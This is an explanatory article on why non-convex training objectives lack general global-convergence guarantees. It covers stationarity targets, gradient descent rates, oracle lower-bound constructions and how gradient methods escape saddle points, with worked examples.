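# Why non-convex training objectives have no general guarantee of global convergence

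## What would a guarantee of global convergence promise?

Training a machine learning model means searching for parameter values that make a numerical measure of error small. This measure, called the objective or the loss, is a function f of d real numbers, the parameters. For large language models, d runs into the billions. Training algorithms go downhill on f in small steps. When f is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), mathematicians have proved that this procedure approaches the lowest value, f*, and have bounded the number of steps it takes. Neural networks have non-convex objectives, for which mathematicians have proved that the slope becomes small and that training can leave one common kind of unstable flat point with little computation. Nobody has proved that a practical number of steps reaches f* on every smooth objective, and theorems show that no such proof is possible for algorithms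 that learn about f only by evaluating it.

The phrase "global convergence" has two meanings. Some textbooks use it for any algorithm that reaches a point of zero slope from every starting position. In the stronger sense, the algorithm brings f within any chosen tolerance of f*. People usually mean the stronger sense when they ask whether training finds the best possible parameters for a model on its training data.

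### What a training algorithm can observe

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of f at x. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent (GD) moves the opposite way, from x to x - η∇f(x), where η is the step size, or learning rate. A network's loss is usually an average over many training examples, and computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from one example, or a small batch, drawn at random. Grosse and Ba show in their slides *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8* that this estimate equals the true gradient on average, so SGD moves in a noisy direction that is downhill in expectation.

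The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, and it describes curvature. For a short step of length t in a direction v,

f(x + tv) ≈ f(x) + t ∇f(x)·v + (t²/2) v·∇²f(x)v.

Where the gradient is zero, the last term determines whether f rises or falls. The function f curves upward along eigenvectors of the Hessian with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues.

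If f could change arbitrarily fast, an algorithm could not use the gradient and Hessian at x to infer anything about f a short distance away. Theorems therefore assume some regularity, usually that f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(x) - ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x - y‖. Equivalently, f(y) stays within (L/2)‖y - x‖² of the tangent plane at x. Some results also require that the Hessian change by at most a constant ρ times the distance moved.

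Theorists measure an algorithm's work using the oracle model, which goes back to Nemirovsky and Yudin. *Descending Everest, Part I* (Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues, 2026) gives a current statement of it. The algorithm queries a point z and receives f(z) and ∇f(z). Apart from these answers, it knows only a few constants of f, such as L. Later queries and the final output may depend on earlier answers in any way. The model counts oracle calls but not the computation between them. GD makes one call per step. For SGD, *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) uses an oracle with noisy gradients, while *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) lets the oracle return every derivative of f at the query point. In all these versions, each answer describes f only at the query point.

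### Four targets, and what one point can show

The point x where an algorithm stops might satisfy any of four conditions, listed from weakest to strongest. The tolerance ε is a small positive number.

| Target | Exact condition | Condition with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary point | ∇f(x) = 0 | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε |
| Second-order stationary point | ∇f(x) = 0 and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and every eigenvalue is at least -√(ρε) |
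| Local minimum | f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y near x | No standard one; theorems use the row above instead |
| Global minimum | f(x) = f* | f(x) - f* ≤ ε |

For twice differentiable functions, a point that meets one of the exact conditions also meets those above it in the table. For instance, a local minimum must have a zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues, since a non-zero gradient or a negative eigenvalue would give a downhill direction. A point that meets one condition need not meet those below it. A saddle point is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, and it is a strict saddle if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. A local minimum is spurious if its value lies above f*. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2024) also uses the threshold -√(ρε). Because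 √(ρε) has the units of curvature, one number ε can set both the gradient and curvature tolerances.

One oracle call is enough to check whether the gradient at x is small. Checking second-order stationarity also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is still a property of f at x alone. But for a large network the Hessian, with its d² entries, is too big to write out, so algorithms estimate the eigenvalue from gradients at neighbouring points.

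Local minimality is harder to check. If the gradient is zero and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is strictly positive, x is a local minimum. If some eigenvalue is zero, the first two derivatives may not determine whether x is a local minimum. For example, x⁴ has a minimum at 0, -x⁴ has a maximum there and x³ has neither, yet all three have zero value, slope and second derivative there. Higher derivatives do not always help either. The function exp(-1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, has a minimum there and its negative has a maximum, yet every derivative of both functions is zero at 0.

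In general, no amount of information about f at x can prove that x is a global minimum. Adding a smooth dip to f away from x, deep enough to fall below f(x), leaves every derivative at x unchanged, but x is not a global minimum of the new function. If f* is known in advance, however, f(x) alone can be enough proof. For example, a squared-error loss is never negative, so parameters with a training loss of exactly zero are globally optimal.

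In practice, even the distinctions in the middle of the table are hard to draw. GD and SGD arrive at a point where the gradient is near zero. Kakade warns students in *Stationary points, non-convex optimization, and more* that it is difficult to tell whether that point is near a saddle point, a local minimum or a global minimum.

### What convexity supplies

A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For differentiable functions this is equivalent to a statement about tangents, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, take as the starting point for their convergence proofs:

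f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y - x) for all x and y.

The gradient at one point thus gives a lower bound on f everywhere, which is exactly what the argument with the added dip said could not exist in general. Set y = x*, a global minimum, and rearrange:

f(x) - f* ≤ ∇f(x)·(x - x*) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x - x*‖.

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero, so every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum and the four targets coincide.

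The inequality is also useful before the gradient reaches zero. If a global minimum lies within distance 10 of x, a gradient norm of 0.001 proves that f(x) is within 0.01 of f*, even if the minimum's exact location is unknown. Rudomanov and colleagues use this test as a stopping rule in their line search, which returns the current point as soon as the radius times the gradient norm falls below the required accuracy. This rule does not require the value of f*.

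The bound on distance is essential because, without it, a small slope does not show that the value is close to the lowest possible. Bandeira and colleagues give the convex function f(x) = ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is below ε everywhere. With ε = 0.001 and x = 1000, the slope is about 0.001 while f(x) is about 1. The function approaches 0 only as x goes to minus infinity, so it has no minimum at any finite x.

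Without convexity, the certificate can fail at any distance, even when f has only one stationary point. Carmon and colleagues cite the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function, a standard hard test problem. At some points its gradient has norm ε, but its value exceeds f* by an amount disproportionately large relative to ε.

### Why network losses are not convex

Common losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex functions of a model's outputs. If the outputs depend linearly on the parameters, as in linear or logistic regression, the loss is convex in the parameters too. In a network with hidden layers, the outputs depend nonlinearly on the parameters, and the loss is generally not convex in them.

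The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its hidden units, so the order of the units does not matter. Swapping two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in parameter space that computes the same function and so has the same loss. A layer of K units has K! such orderings. Course slides from EPFL extend the count to m hidden layers of n units each, which give at least (n!)^m equivalent minima. For nine layers of ten units, this is about 10⁵⁹.

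Grosse and Ba use the symmetry to prove that the loss is not convex. Averaging a good solution's parameters over all K! orderings of the hidden units makes those units identical, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. If the loss were convex, the averaged network would have to be at least as good as the original, but it is worse on any task that needs more than one distinct unit.

Averaging two perfect solutions can give a bad one, even in a network with only two hidden units. Let the output be max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) and the target be |x|. The weights (1, -1) and (-1, 1) both fit the target perfectly, since they are the same two units in a different order. Their average is (0, 0), which gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Sarkar's *Non-Convex optimization and shape of minima* uses the same two weight settings in a classification example and notes that every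 setting with w₁ = w₂ has high loss, so the two good solutions lie on opposite sides of a line of bad ones.

Permutation symmetry rules out convexity, and with it the convex certificate, but it does not show that a network has spurious local minima. The reordered copies are all equally good, so it does not matter which one an algorithm reaches.

### A worked example

The function f(a, b) = ½(ab - 1)² is the squared error of about the smallest network possible: one hidden unit with no activation function, weights a and b, input 1 and target 1. Its lowest value is f* = 0. The gradient and Hessian are

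∇f = ((ab - 1)b, (ab - 1)a), and ∇²f has rows (b², 2ab - 1) and (2ab - 1, a²).

The gradient is zero only when ab = 1 or a = b = 0. The points (1, 1) and (-1, -1) satisfy ab = 1 and are global minima. Their midpoint is the origin, where f = ½. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so f is not convex.

At the origin the Hessian has rows (0, -1) and (-1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and -1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Along the line a = b = t the function is ½(t² - 1)², which falls from ½ to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Along a = -b = t it is ½(t² + 1)², which rises as t moves away from 0. Gradient descent that starts exactly on this second line, with a small step size, converges to the saddle.

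The convex certificate is badly wrong near the saddle. At (0.01, 0.01), the gradient norm is about 0.014 and the nearer of the two minima, (1, 1), is about 1.4 away. For a convex function, these numbers would prove that f is within 0.02 of its lowest value, but the actual gap is almost ½.

With a single hidden unit, there are no units to swap, but changing the sign of both weights takes (1, 1) to (-1, -1). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists sign flips, permutations and positive scaling as the three well-known changes of parameters that leave a network's function unchanged. Scaling applies here too. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing b by it preserves ab, so the minima form two curves rather than two isolated points. At (1, 1) the Hessian eigenvalues are 2 and 0, with the zero in the direction of the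 curve, so a test that requires strictly positive eigenvalues does not identify this global minimum.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) plots the function log(1 + ½((w₁ + w₂ - 3)² + (w₁w₂ - 2)²)), which doesn't change when w₁ and w₂ are swapped. Its global minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1). A saddle lies between them on the line w₁ = w₂, near (1.44, 1.44), which is close to their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5).

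Neither function has a spurious local minimum in the region between its two solutions, and ½(ab - 1)² has none anywhere. The general proof that downhill steps lead to f* doesn't apply to non-convex functions, but the steps may well lead there on a particular one.

### A guarantee covers a class of functions

Asking how many oracle calls an algorithm needs is trivial for any single function, because a program can simply print the answer. For example, a program that prints (1, 1) minimises ½(ab - 1)² with no calls. The question is meaningful only when the same algorithm has to work on many functions, with no advance information about which one it will be given.

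Carmon and colleagues measure an algorithm by the number of calls it needs on its hardest function in the class, and define the complexity of the class as the smallest such number over all algorithms. Formally, this is the infimum over algorithms A of the supremum over functions f of the number of calls A needs on f. The order of the infimum and supremum matters because the hardest function may depend on the algorithm. To prove an upper bound, it is enough to find one algorithm that succeeds within that many calls on every function in the class. A lower bound of N calls means that every algorithm making fewer calls fails on some function in the class, though not necessarily the same one. For randomised algorithms, Carmon and colleagues count the calls needed to succeed with probability at least one half.

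The class under study contains smooth functions of every dimension whose value at the starting point is at most Δ above their lowest value. A bound is dimension-free if it does not depend on the dimension d. Such bounds matter for training because d is so large.

A lower bound for the class of all L-smooth functions is thus compatible with GD doing well on every network anyone has trained, since the hard functions may look nothing like a network's loss. Likewise, a thousand successful training runs do not establish a guarantee for the class. Theorists can also narrow the class by assuming convexity or a weaker condition that still guarantees convergence to f*.

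A general guarantee of global convergence would mean that a single algorithm works for every dimension d and every L-smooth f with a global minimum within distance R of the starting point x₀. The algorithm would return a point x with f(x) - f* ≤ ε after a number of oracle calls at most polynomial in d, L, R and 1/ε. The bound R is needed because otherwise the global minimum could be arbitrarily far away, and no fixed number of calls would be enough. If the goal is only a point with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, ordinary gradient descent can find it, and with a bound on f(x₀) - f* in place of R, the number of calls does not depend on d.

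## What does a shrinking gradient prove?

On an L-smooth function, gradient descent reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε within 2LΔ/ε² steps, where Δ = f(x₀) - f* is the gap between the starting value and the lowest value. The short proof shows why this bound doesn't depend on the dimension, and why the theorem gives no information about how close f is to f* when the algorithm stops.

### From one step to many

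The tangent-plane bound from the previous section gives

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y - x) + (L/2)‖y - x‖².

Substituting the gradient descent step y = x - η∇f(x) turns this into

f(y) ≤ f(x) - η(1 - Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

Any step size between 0 and 2/L therefore lowers f, unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). This result is the descent lemma. He and Jiang (2026) note in *Gradient Descent Achieves $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Convergence* that f(x) = Lx²/2 attains equality, and that a step size above 2/L increases this function. A better bound on a single step would need a further assumption about f.

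Now take N steps of size 1/L and add up the N inequalities. Every intermediate value f(x₁), ..., f(x_N₋₁) cancels, which leaves

(1/(2L)) · (‖∇f(x₀)‖² + ... + ‖∇f(x_N₋₁)‖²) ≤ f(x₀) - f(x_N) ≤ Δ.

The smallest of N numbers is at most their average, so at least one of these points has ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2LΔ/N. This bound is at most ε² once N reaches 2LΔ/ε². Each step from a point with gradient norm above ε lowers f by more than ε²/(2L), and f can fall by at most Δ in total, so there can be at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps.

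With L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200,000 steps, regardless of how many parameters f has. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred. The number of parameters can matter indirectly, since L and Δ may grow as a network gets larger.

The guarantee covers the visited point with the smallest gradient, which need not be the last. On the function ½(ab - 1)² from the previous section, gradient descent started at (0.01, 0.01), near the saddle, has an initial gradient norm of 0.014. With small steps, the norm rises to about 0.54 before it shrinks towards zero at (1, 1). The norm must tend to zero because the sum of squares above stays below 2LΔ however large N is. But the proof gives no rate for the last point, so an algorithm should stop as soon as it reaches a small gradient, or store the point with the smallest one.

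### Chains of hidden coordinates

Carmon and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm can improve on the ε⁻² rate for all L-smooth functions. Their bound covers randomised algorithms, and it holds even if every oracle call returns all the derivatives of f. The proof uses a function of T coordinates built like a chain:

F(x) = -Ψ(1)Φ(x₁) + the sum over i = 2, ..., T of [Ψ(-xᵢ₋₁)Φ(-xᵢ) - Ψ(xᵢ₋₁)Φ(xᵢ)].

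Here Φ is a smooth increasing function, and Ψ is zero up to ½ and positive beyond it. The term that links xᵢ₋₁ to xᵢ is therefore flat until xᵢ₋₁ has moved more than ½ away from zero. Gradient descent, like most standard methods, starts at the origin and changes a coordinate only after a call returns a non-zero derivative for it. On this function, each call allows at most one more coordinate to become non-zero. The gradient norm stays above 1 as long as the last coordinate is zero, so T calls are not enough to make it small.

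The length of the chain depends on how far f is allowed to fall. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* shows that F falls by at most 12 per link and is 152-smooth. If F is rescaled to be L-smooth, with a gradient norm above ε instead of 1, it falls by at most 12 × 152 × ε²/L per link. A total fall of Δ then allows about LΔ/(1824ε²) links. The upper bound is also proportional to LΔ/ε², but its constant is much larger. For L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the chain proves that some function needs more than 54 calls, while gradient descent is guaranteed to need no more than 200,000.

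Carmon and colleagues prevent an algorithm from guessing the later coordinates by placing the chain in a larger space and rotating it. Against a deterministic algorithm, they choose the rotation in response to its queries, so that the next link always lies in a direction the algorithm has not explored. This takes 1 + 2T dimensions. Against a randomised algorithm, they draw the rotation at random beforehand, which works with high probability in a dimension of order T² log T. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* shows that in high enough dimension, querying many points in parallel, even a number polynomial in d, does not improve the rate at which the number of rounds grows.

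### Shortcuts in low dimensions

A chain needs many dimensions, but the ε⁻² bound holds even in one dimension for deterministic algorithms that use only gradients. Chewi, Bubeck and Salim (2022), in *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions*, take L = Δ = 1, since rescaling f and x reduces every other case to this one. Their oracle returns a slope of -ε at every query. A function with that slope everywhere would fall by 1, the most that Δ allows, over an interval of length 1/ε. But between two queries a distance ℓ apart, f can climb before its slope returns to -ε, for a net change of ℓ(ℓ/4 - ε). If the algorithm makes fewer than 1/(32ε²) queries, the gaps are wide enough for these climbs to cancel the fall. The resulting function is a valid 1-smooth function, and none of the slopes returned to the algorithm is smaller than ε in size.

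This argument fails if the algorithm picks its queries at random, because the function can no longer be constructed to suit them. On a line, a point drawn at random from an interval of length 2/ε lands where the slope is small or positive with probability of order ε. If the slope is negative at one point and positive at another to its right, a stationary point lies between them, and bisection finds it. Chewi and colleagues show that this reduces the number of queries to order 1/ε. If the oracle also returns function values, the number falls to order log(1/ε).

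They conjectured that randomness would stop helping gradient-only methods in two dimensions. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, refuted this with a randomised method that needs about ε^(-4/3) gradients in two dimensions. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, however, the method needs about ε^(-(d-1)) gradients, which is no better than gradient descent. None of these shortcuts helps train a model with billions of parameters.

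### Noisy gradients

The bound for SGD is larger. If the expected squared error of each gradient estimate is at most σ² and ε ≤ σ, SGD brings the expected gradient norm down to ε using on the order of LΔσ²/ε⁴ gradient estimates. Halving ε multiplies this number by 16, compared with 4 when the gradients are exact.

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* proves that this rate is optimal too, by adding noise to the chain. The noise affects only the derivative for the next undiscovered coordinate. With a small probability p, the oracle returns that derivative multiplied by 1/p, and otherwise it returns zero, so the average is correct. The limit on the noise allows p to be as small as order ε²/σ², so each link takes about σ²/ε² calls to discover. Multiplying by the LΔ/ε² links gives the bound. The rate can be improved to ε⁻³ if gradient estimates computed from the same random sample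 change little, on average, between nearby points.

### Smoother functions and a gap that closed in 2026

The ε⁻² rate assumes only that the gradient changes gradually. If the Hessian also changes gradually, with Lipschitz constant ρ, an algorithm that sees only values and gradients can reach a stationary point in order ε^(-7/4) calls. Li and Lin (2022), in *Restarted Nonconvex Accelerated Gradient Descent*, proved this rate without the logarithmic factor in earlier results. The best lower bound at the time was ε^(-12/7), from Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*. The exponents differ by only 1/28, a factor of about 1.2 at ε = 0.01, but nobody knew which bound was tight.

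The upper bound turned out to be tight. In June 2026, Dongruo Zhou raised the lower bound for deterministic algorithms to ε^(-7/4) in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. His construction replaces each coordinate of the chain with a block of coordinates that is itself slow to cross. In October 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues extended the result to randomised algorithms in *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization*. Their version has about ε^(-3/2) stages, and each stage reveals a new quadratic problem that takes about ε^(-1/4) calls to solve, for a total of about ε^(-7/4) calls.

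The faster methods had relied on momentum or other additions to gradient descent. In November He and Jiang showed that changing the step size is enough. Their schedule mixes short steps with a few very long ones, some far above the 2/L limit. A long step on its own could raise f, but when f is quadratic, the order of the steps ensures that f falls over the whole sequence. A gradually changing Hessian makes f nearly quadratic over short distances. The 30 steps in one of their sequences add up to 199/L, compared with 30/L for ordinary gradient descent.

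In high dimensions, the upper and lower bounds now agree in every row of the following table, apart from a logarithmic factor in the convex case.

| Assumption on f | What a call returns | Calls to reach gradient norm ε |
|---|---|---|
| L-smooth | Value and gradient | ε⁻² |
| L-smooth and convex | Value and gradient | ε⁻¹ |
| L-smooth, gradually changing Hessian | Value and gradient | ε^(-7/4) |
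| Gradually changing Hessian | Value, gradient and Hessian | ε^(-3/2) |
| L-smooth | Noisy gradient | ε⁻⁴ |

### A small gradient in the wrong valley

All these rates concern the size of the gradient. The function f(x) = (x² - 1)² + 0.3x shows how little that can reveal about the value of f. It has two valleys with a hump between them, and the term 0.3x tilts the graph so that the left valley is deeper. The derivative, 4x³ - 4x + 0.3, is zero at three points:

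| x | f(x) | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| -1.036 | -0.305 | Global minimum |
| 0.075 | 1.011 | Local maximum |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | Spurious local minimum |

Gradient descent starts at x = 1, where f and its slope are both 0.3. The second derivative is at most 8 between 0.960 and 1, so the descent lemma applies there with L = 8 and a step size of 1/8. The first step leads to 0.9625, where the slope is 0.017, and the second to about 0.9604, where it is 0.0019. The slope is now below the target ε = 0.01 after two steps, although the general bound allows about 97,000. Yet f has fallen by only 0.006 out of a possible 0.605. Further steps converge to x = 0.960 and barely reduce f.

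The second derivative does not distinguish the two valleys either, because it is positive at the bottom of both, about 7.1 on the right and 8.9 on the left. With small steps, gradient descent ends in the right valley if it starts anywhere to the right of 0.075, and in the left valley if it starts anywhere to the left of it.

The theorem holds here, and its proof shows why the result can still be so poor. The proof uses the lowest value f* only at the end, as a lower bound on f that gives f(x₀) - f(x_N) ≤ Δ. It does not require f(x_N) to be close to f*. Deepening the left valley to -100 would increase Δ and so weaken the bound, but it would not change the path from x = 1.

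### Is stationarity the wrong target?

Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization*, call a vanishing gradient norm "often a weak proxy for actual optimization success". They point out that the gradient alone does not distinguish a global minimum from any other stationary point, so an algorithm can satisfy the theory while its objective value is arbitrarily bad. They add that in some long training runs the gradient norm rises towards the end.

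The double well supports their main objection, and the theorists who prove these rates do not dispute it. Carmon and colleagues write that for arbitrary smooth functions near-stationarity is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". They study near-stationarity because a method that had to bring f close to f* on every smooth function would need a number of calls exponential in d, while the number needed to find a small gradient does not depend on d. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that stationarity is the standard objective because finding a global minimum is generally intractable without additional structure.

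This defence holds for the class as a whole, though algorithms can also avoid strict saddles with little extra computation if the Hessian changes gradually. Gruntkowska and colleagues do not offer a way to reach f* with less computation for every smooth function, since each step of their method minimises f over an entire ball, which they acknowledge is generally intractable. The objection does not always apply to narrower classes of functions. Carmon and colleagues cite work on phase retrieval and matrix completion showing that, for certain formulations, all first- or second-order stationary points are global minima or close to them.

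## How do training algorithms escape saddle points, and how long does it take?

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² - x₂² has a strict saddle at the origin, where it curves upward along the first axis and downward along the second. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) begins with this example. The gradient is (2x₁, -2x₂), so a gradient descent step of size ¼ halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. The time spent near the saddle therefore depends on how far x₂ has to grow.

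| Starting value of x₂ | Steps until x₂ reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 35 |
| 10⁻¹² | 69 |
| 0 | Never |

Starting a million times closer to the first axis adds only 34 steps. But an algorithm that stops at the first small gradient would end before escaping the saddle point. From (1, 10⁻⁶), the gradient norm falls below 0.01 after eight steps, while x₂ is still tiny.

If x₂ starts at a random point between -1 and 1, the algorithm is still near the saddle after t steps only if x₂ started within (2/3)^t of zero. The probability of such a start is (2/3)^t, which is less than one in a million for t = 35.

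### Almost every start avoids strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a version of this for general functions in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Suppose f is L-smooth with a continuous Hessian, the step size η is below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Then GD has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. The starting points that do lead to the saddle have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume, just as a line fills no area in the plane. For the two-weight network loss ½(ab - 1)² from the first section, these points include the line a = -b.

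The proof treats one step of GD as a map g(x) = x - η∇f(x). Close to a saddle, g multiplies a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 - ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor is larger than 1 and the displacement grows. If f were exactly quadratic, only displacements with no component along the eigenvectors with negative λ could stay small, and these displacements form a flat subspace with fewer than d dimensions. When f is not quadratic, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems theory shows that all nearby points whose paths stay near the saddle forever lie on a smooth, possibly curved surface with fewer than d dimensions, which has zero volume.

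A path that starts far away and converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of steps. To find all such starting points, Lee and colleagues run g backwards from the surface for one step, two steps and so on. When η is below 1/L, g is one-to-one and has a smooth inverse, so each backward step maps a set of zero volume to another set of zero volume. The union of these sets over all numbers of steps also has zero volume.

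The argument can fail at η = 1/L. If f has curvature exactly L in some direction throughout a region, a single step gives every point in that region the same coordinate in that direction, so the step could move a set with positive volume onto the surface.

The saddle must also be strict. The function x² + y³ has a saddle at the origin, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. With small steps, GD moves y from any small positive value towards zero, so it converges to this saddle from half of all nearby starting points.

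The 2016 theorem handles saddles one at a time, so it applies only when there are countably many. Neural networks can have continuous families of saddles, because the scaling symmetry from the first section places each saddle with non-zero weights on a curve of saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extended the result to saddles that are not isolated, and to some functions that are not L-smooth everywhere. In *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) covered all the saddles with countably many small neighbourhoods, and proved that other algorithms, including coordinate descent and mirror descent, also almost always avoid saddles. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points: The case of vanishing step-sizes* (2019) covers step sizes that shrink towards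 zero.

The theorem does not show that GD reaches a local minimum, because a path that goes to infinity or otherwise fails to converge satisfies it trivially. To conclude that the limit is a local minimum, Lee and colleagues also assume that the path converges and that every saddle is strict. A bounded path converges if f is analytic, meaning that f equals its Taylor series near every point.

The theorem also gives no upper limit on how long escape takes. Lee and colleagues derive convergence rates for the final approach to a minimum, but they don't bound the time spent near saddles along the way.

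### One saddle after another

With a single saddle, gradient descent is slow only from starting points that training would not normally use. Du and colleagues describe two, one in an extremely thin band around the first axis and the other far away on a long slope that leads to the saddle. On their slope, x₂ halves at every step, so gradient descent from distance R takes about R steps to reach the saddle and then about 1.7R steps to escape. The escape takes exponentially long only if R is exponentially large.

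A sequence of saddles can slow GD down from ordinary starting points. Du and colleagues explain why with a function made of three pieces. With equal curvatures, the pieces are:

- -x₁² + x₂² while both coordinates are between 0 and 1
- (x₁ - 2)² - x₂² once x₁ has passed 1
- (x₁ - 2)² + (x₂ - 2)² once x₂ has passed 1 as well

In one example, the objective has saddles at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a minimum at (2, 2). The algorithm starts at (0.1, 0.1) with a step size of ¼. Near the first saddle, each step increases x₁ by 50% and halves x₂. After six steps x₁ is 1.14, so the algorithm has escaped, but x₂ has shrunk to 0.0016. To escape the second saddle, x₂ has to grow, and this takes 16 steps because the steps spent escaping the first saddle brought the path closer to the second.

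With d coordinates, each one shrinks while it waits for its turn to grow. If they all start at 0.1, the delays build up as follows:

| Saddle | Steps to escape it | Total steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 44 | 66 |
| 4 | 119 | 185 |
| 10 | about 47,000 | about 75,000 |

The ratio between successive totals starts at about 3.7 and falls towards 2.7, so escaping twenty saddles takes about 1.6 billion steps. If a random nudge reset the next coordinate to about 0.01 on arrival at each saddle, every escape would take about 12 steps.

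The three-piece function jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Du and colleagues smooth these jumps with polynomials, reflect the function in every coordinate and extend it to all of space. The resulting function has 2^d symmetric minima, and GD passes about d saddles on the way to any of them. The smoothness constants L and ρ grow at most polynomially with d. From a start drawn uniformly from the cube [-1, 1]^d, GD with any step size up to 1/L stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for exponentially many steps, e^Ω(d). Perturbed gradient descent (PGD), which adds small random nudges, gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d, with probability at least 1 - e^(-d). A similar result holds for Gaussian starting points.

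For the constants in their proof, GD needs more than 3.72^(d-1) steps, which is about 190 for d = 5 and 136,000 for d = 10. They also ran both algorithms at these two values of d, with several ratios of upward to downward curvature and with PGD's nudges limited to 0.027. GD took longer at each successive saddle, by a roughly constant factor that was larger when the upward curvature was stronger. PGD took about the same number of steps at every saddle and was faster in every experiment.

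These experiments confirm the analysis, but on a function designed to slow GD down, so they don't show how often training meets such a sequence of saddles. The minima also lie well outside the starting cube, and Du and colleagues leave open whether GD can be this slow when the minima are inside it. They cite computing matrix square roots as a problem where GD provably stays away from saddles.

The slowdown can occur even in two dimensions. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranges n saddles like a staircase in the plane, so that GD alternates between moving right and moving up. The number of steps grows exponentially with n. In a simulation with nine saddles, GD eventually became permanently stuck because rounding put the iterate exactly on the line that leads to a saddle. The measure-zero theorem does not rule out this failure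 because it assumes exact arithmetic. A version with Gaussian noise at each step reached the minimum.

### Perturbed gradient descent, line by line

In 2015, Ge, Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with noise added at every step escapes strict saddles in polynomial time. The number of steps in their result grows at least as fast as d⁴, where d is the number of parameters, according to *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017). For a billion parameters, d⁴ is 10³⁶. Jin and colleagues reduced the dependence on d to a power of log d by adding noise only when the gradient is small.

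Their algorithm assumes that f is L-smooth and that its Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable failure probability δ. The settings depend on a number k proportional to log(dLΔ/(ε²δ)), where Δ is again the gap between the starting value and f*. Leaving out constant factors, each iteration has three lines:

1. If the gradient norm is at most ε/k², and the last nudge was more than kL/√(ρε) steps ago, save the current point x̃ and move to a random point in the ball of radius ε/(k²L) around it.
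2. If the last nudge was exactly kL/√(ρε) steps ago, and f is not at least √(ε³/ρ)/k³ lower than at x̃, stop and return x̃.
3. Take an ordinary gradient descent step, with η of order 1/L.

Line 1 applies only where the gradient is too small to guarantee much progress. The waiting period gives the nudge time to grow. For example, if L = 10, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a second-order stationary point may have eigenvalues down to -√(ρε) = -0.1. Along a direction with curvature -0.1, a step of size 0.1 multiplies a displacement by 1.01, so 100 steps multiply it by about 2.7. The algorithm waits for k · L/√(ρε) steps, which is 100k steps in this example.

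Line 2 tests the curvature without computing a Hessian. If the Hessian at x̃ had an eigenvalue below -√(ρε), the nudge would almost certainly have led to a larger fall in f. A small fall is therefore strong evidence that x̃ is an ε-second-order stationary point, so the algorithm returns it.

With probability at least 1 - δ, PGD returns such a point after a number of steps of order

(LΔ/ε²) · log⁴(dLΔ/(ε²δ)).

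Apart from the logarithm, this matches the bound for finding a small gradient in the previous section.

### Why the unlucky starting points form a thin band

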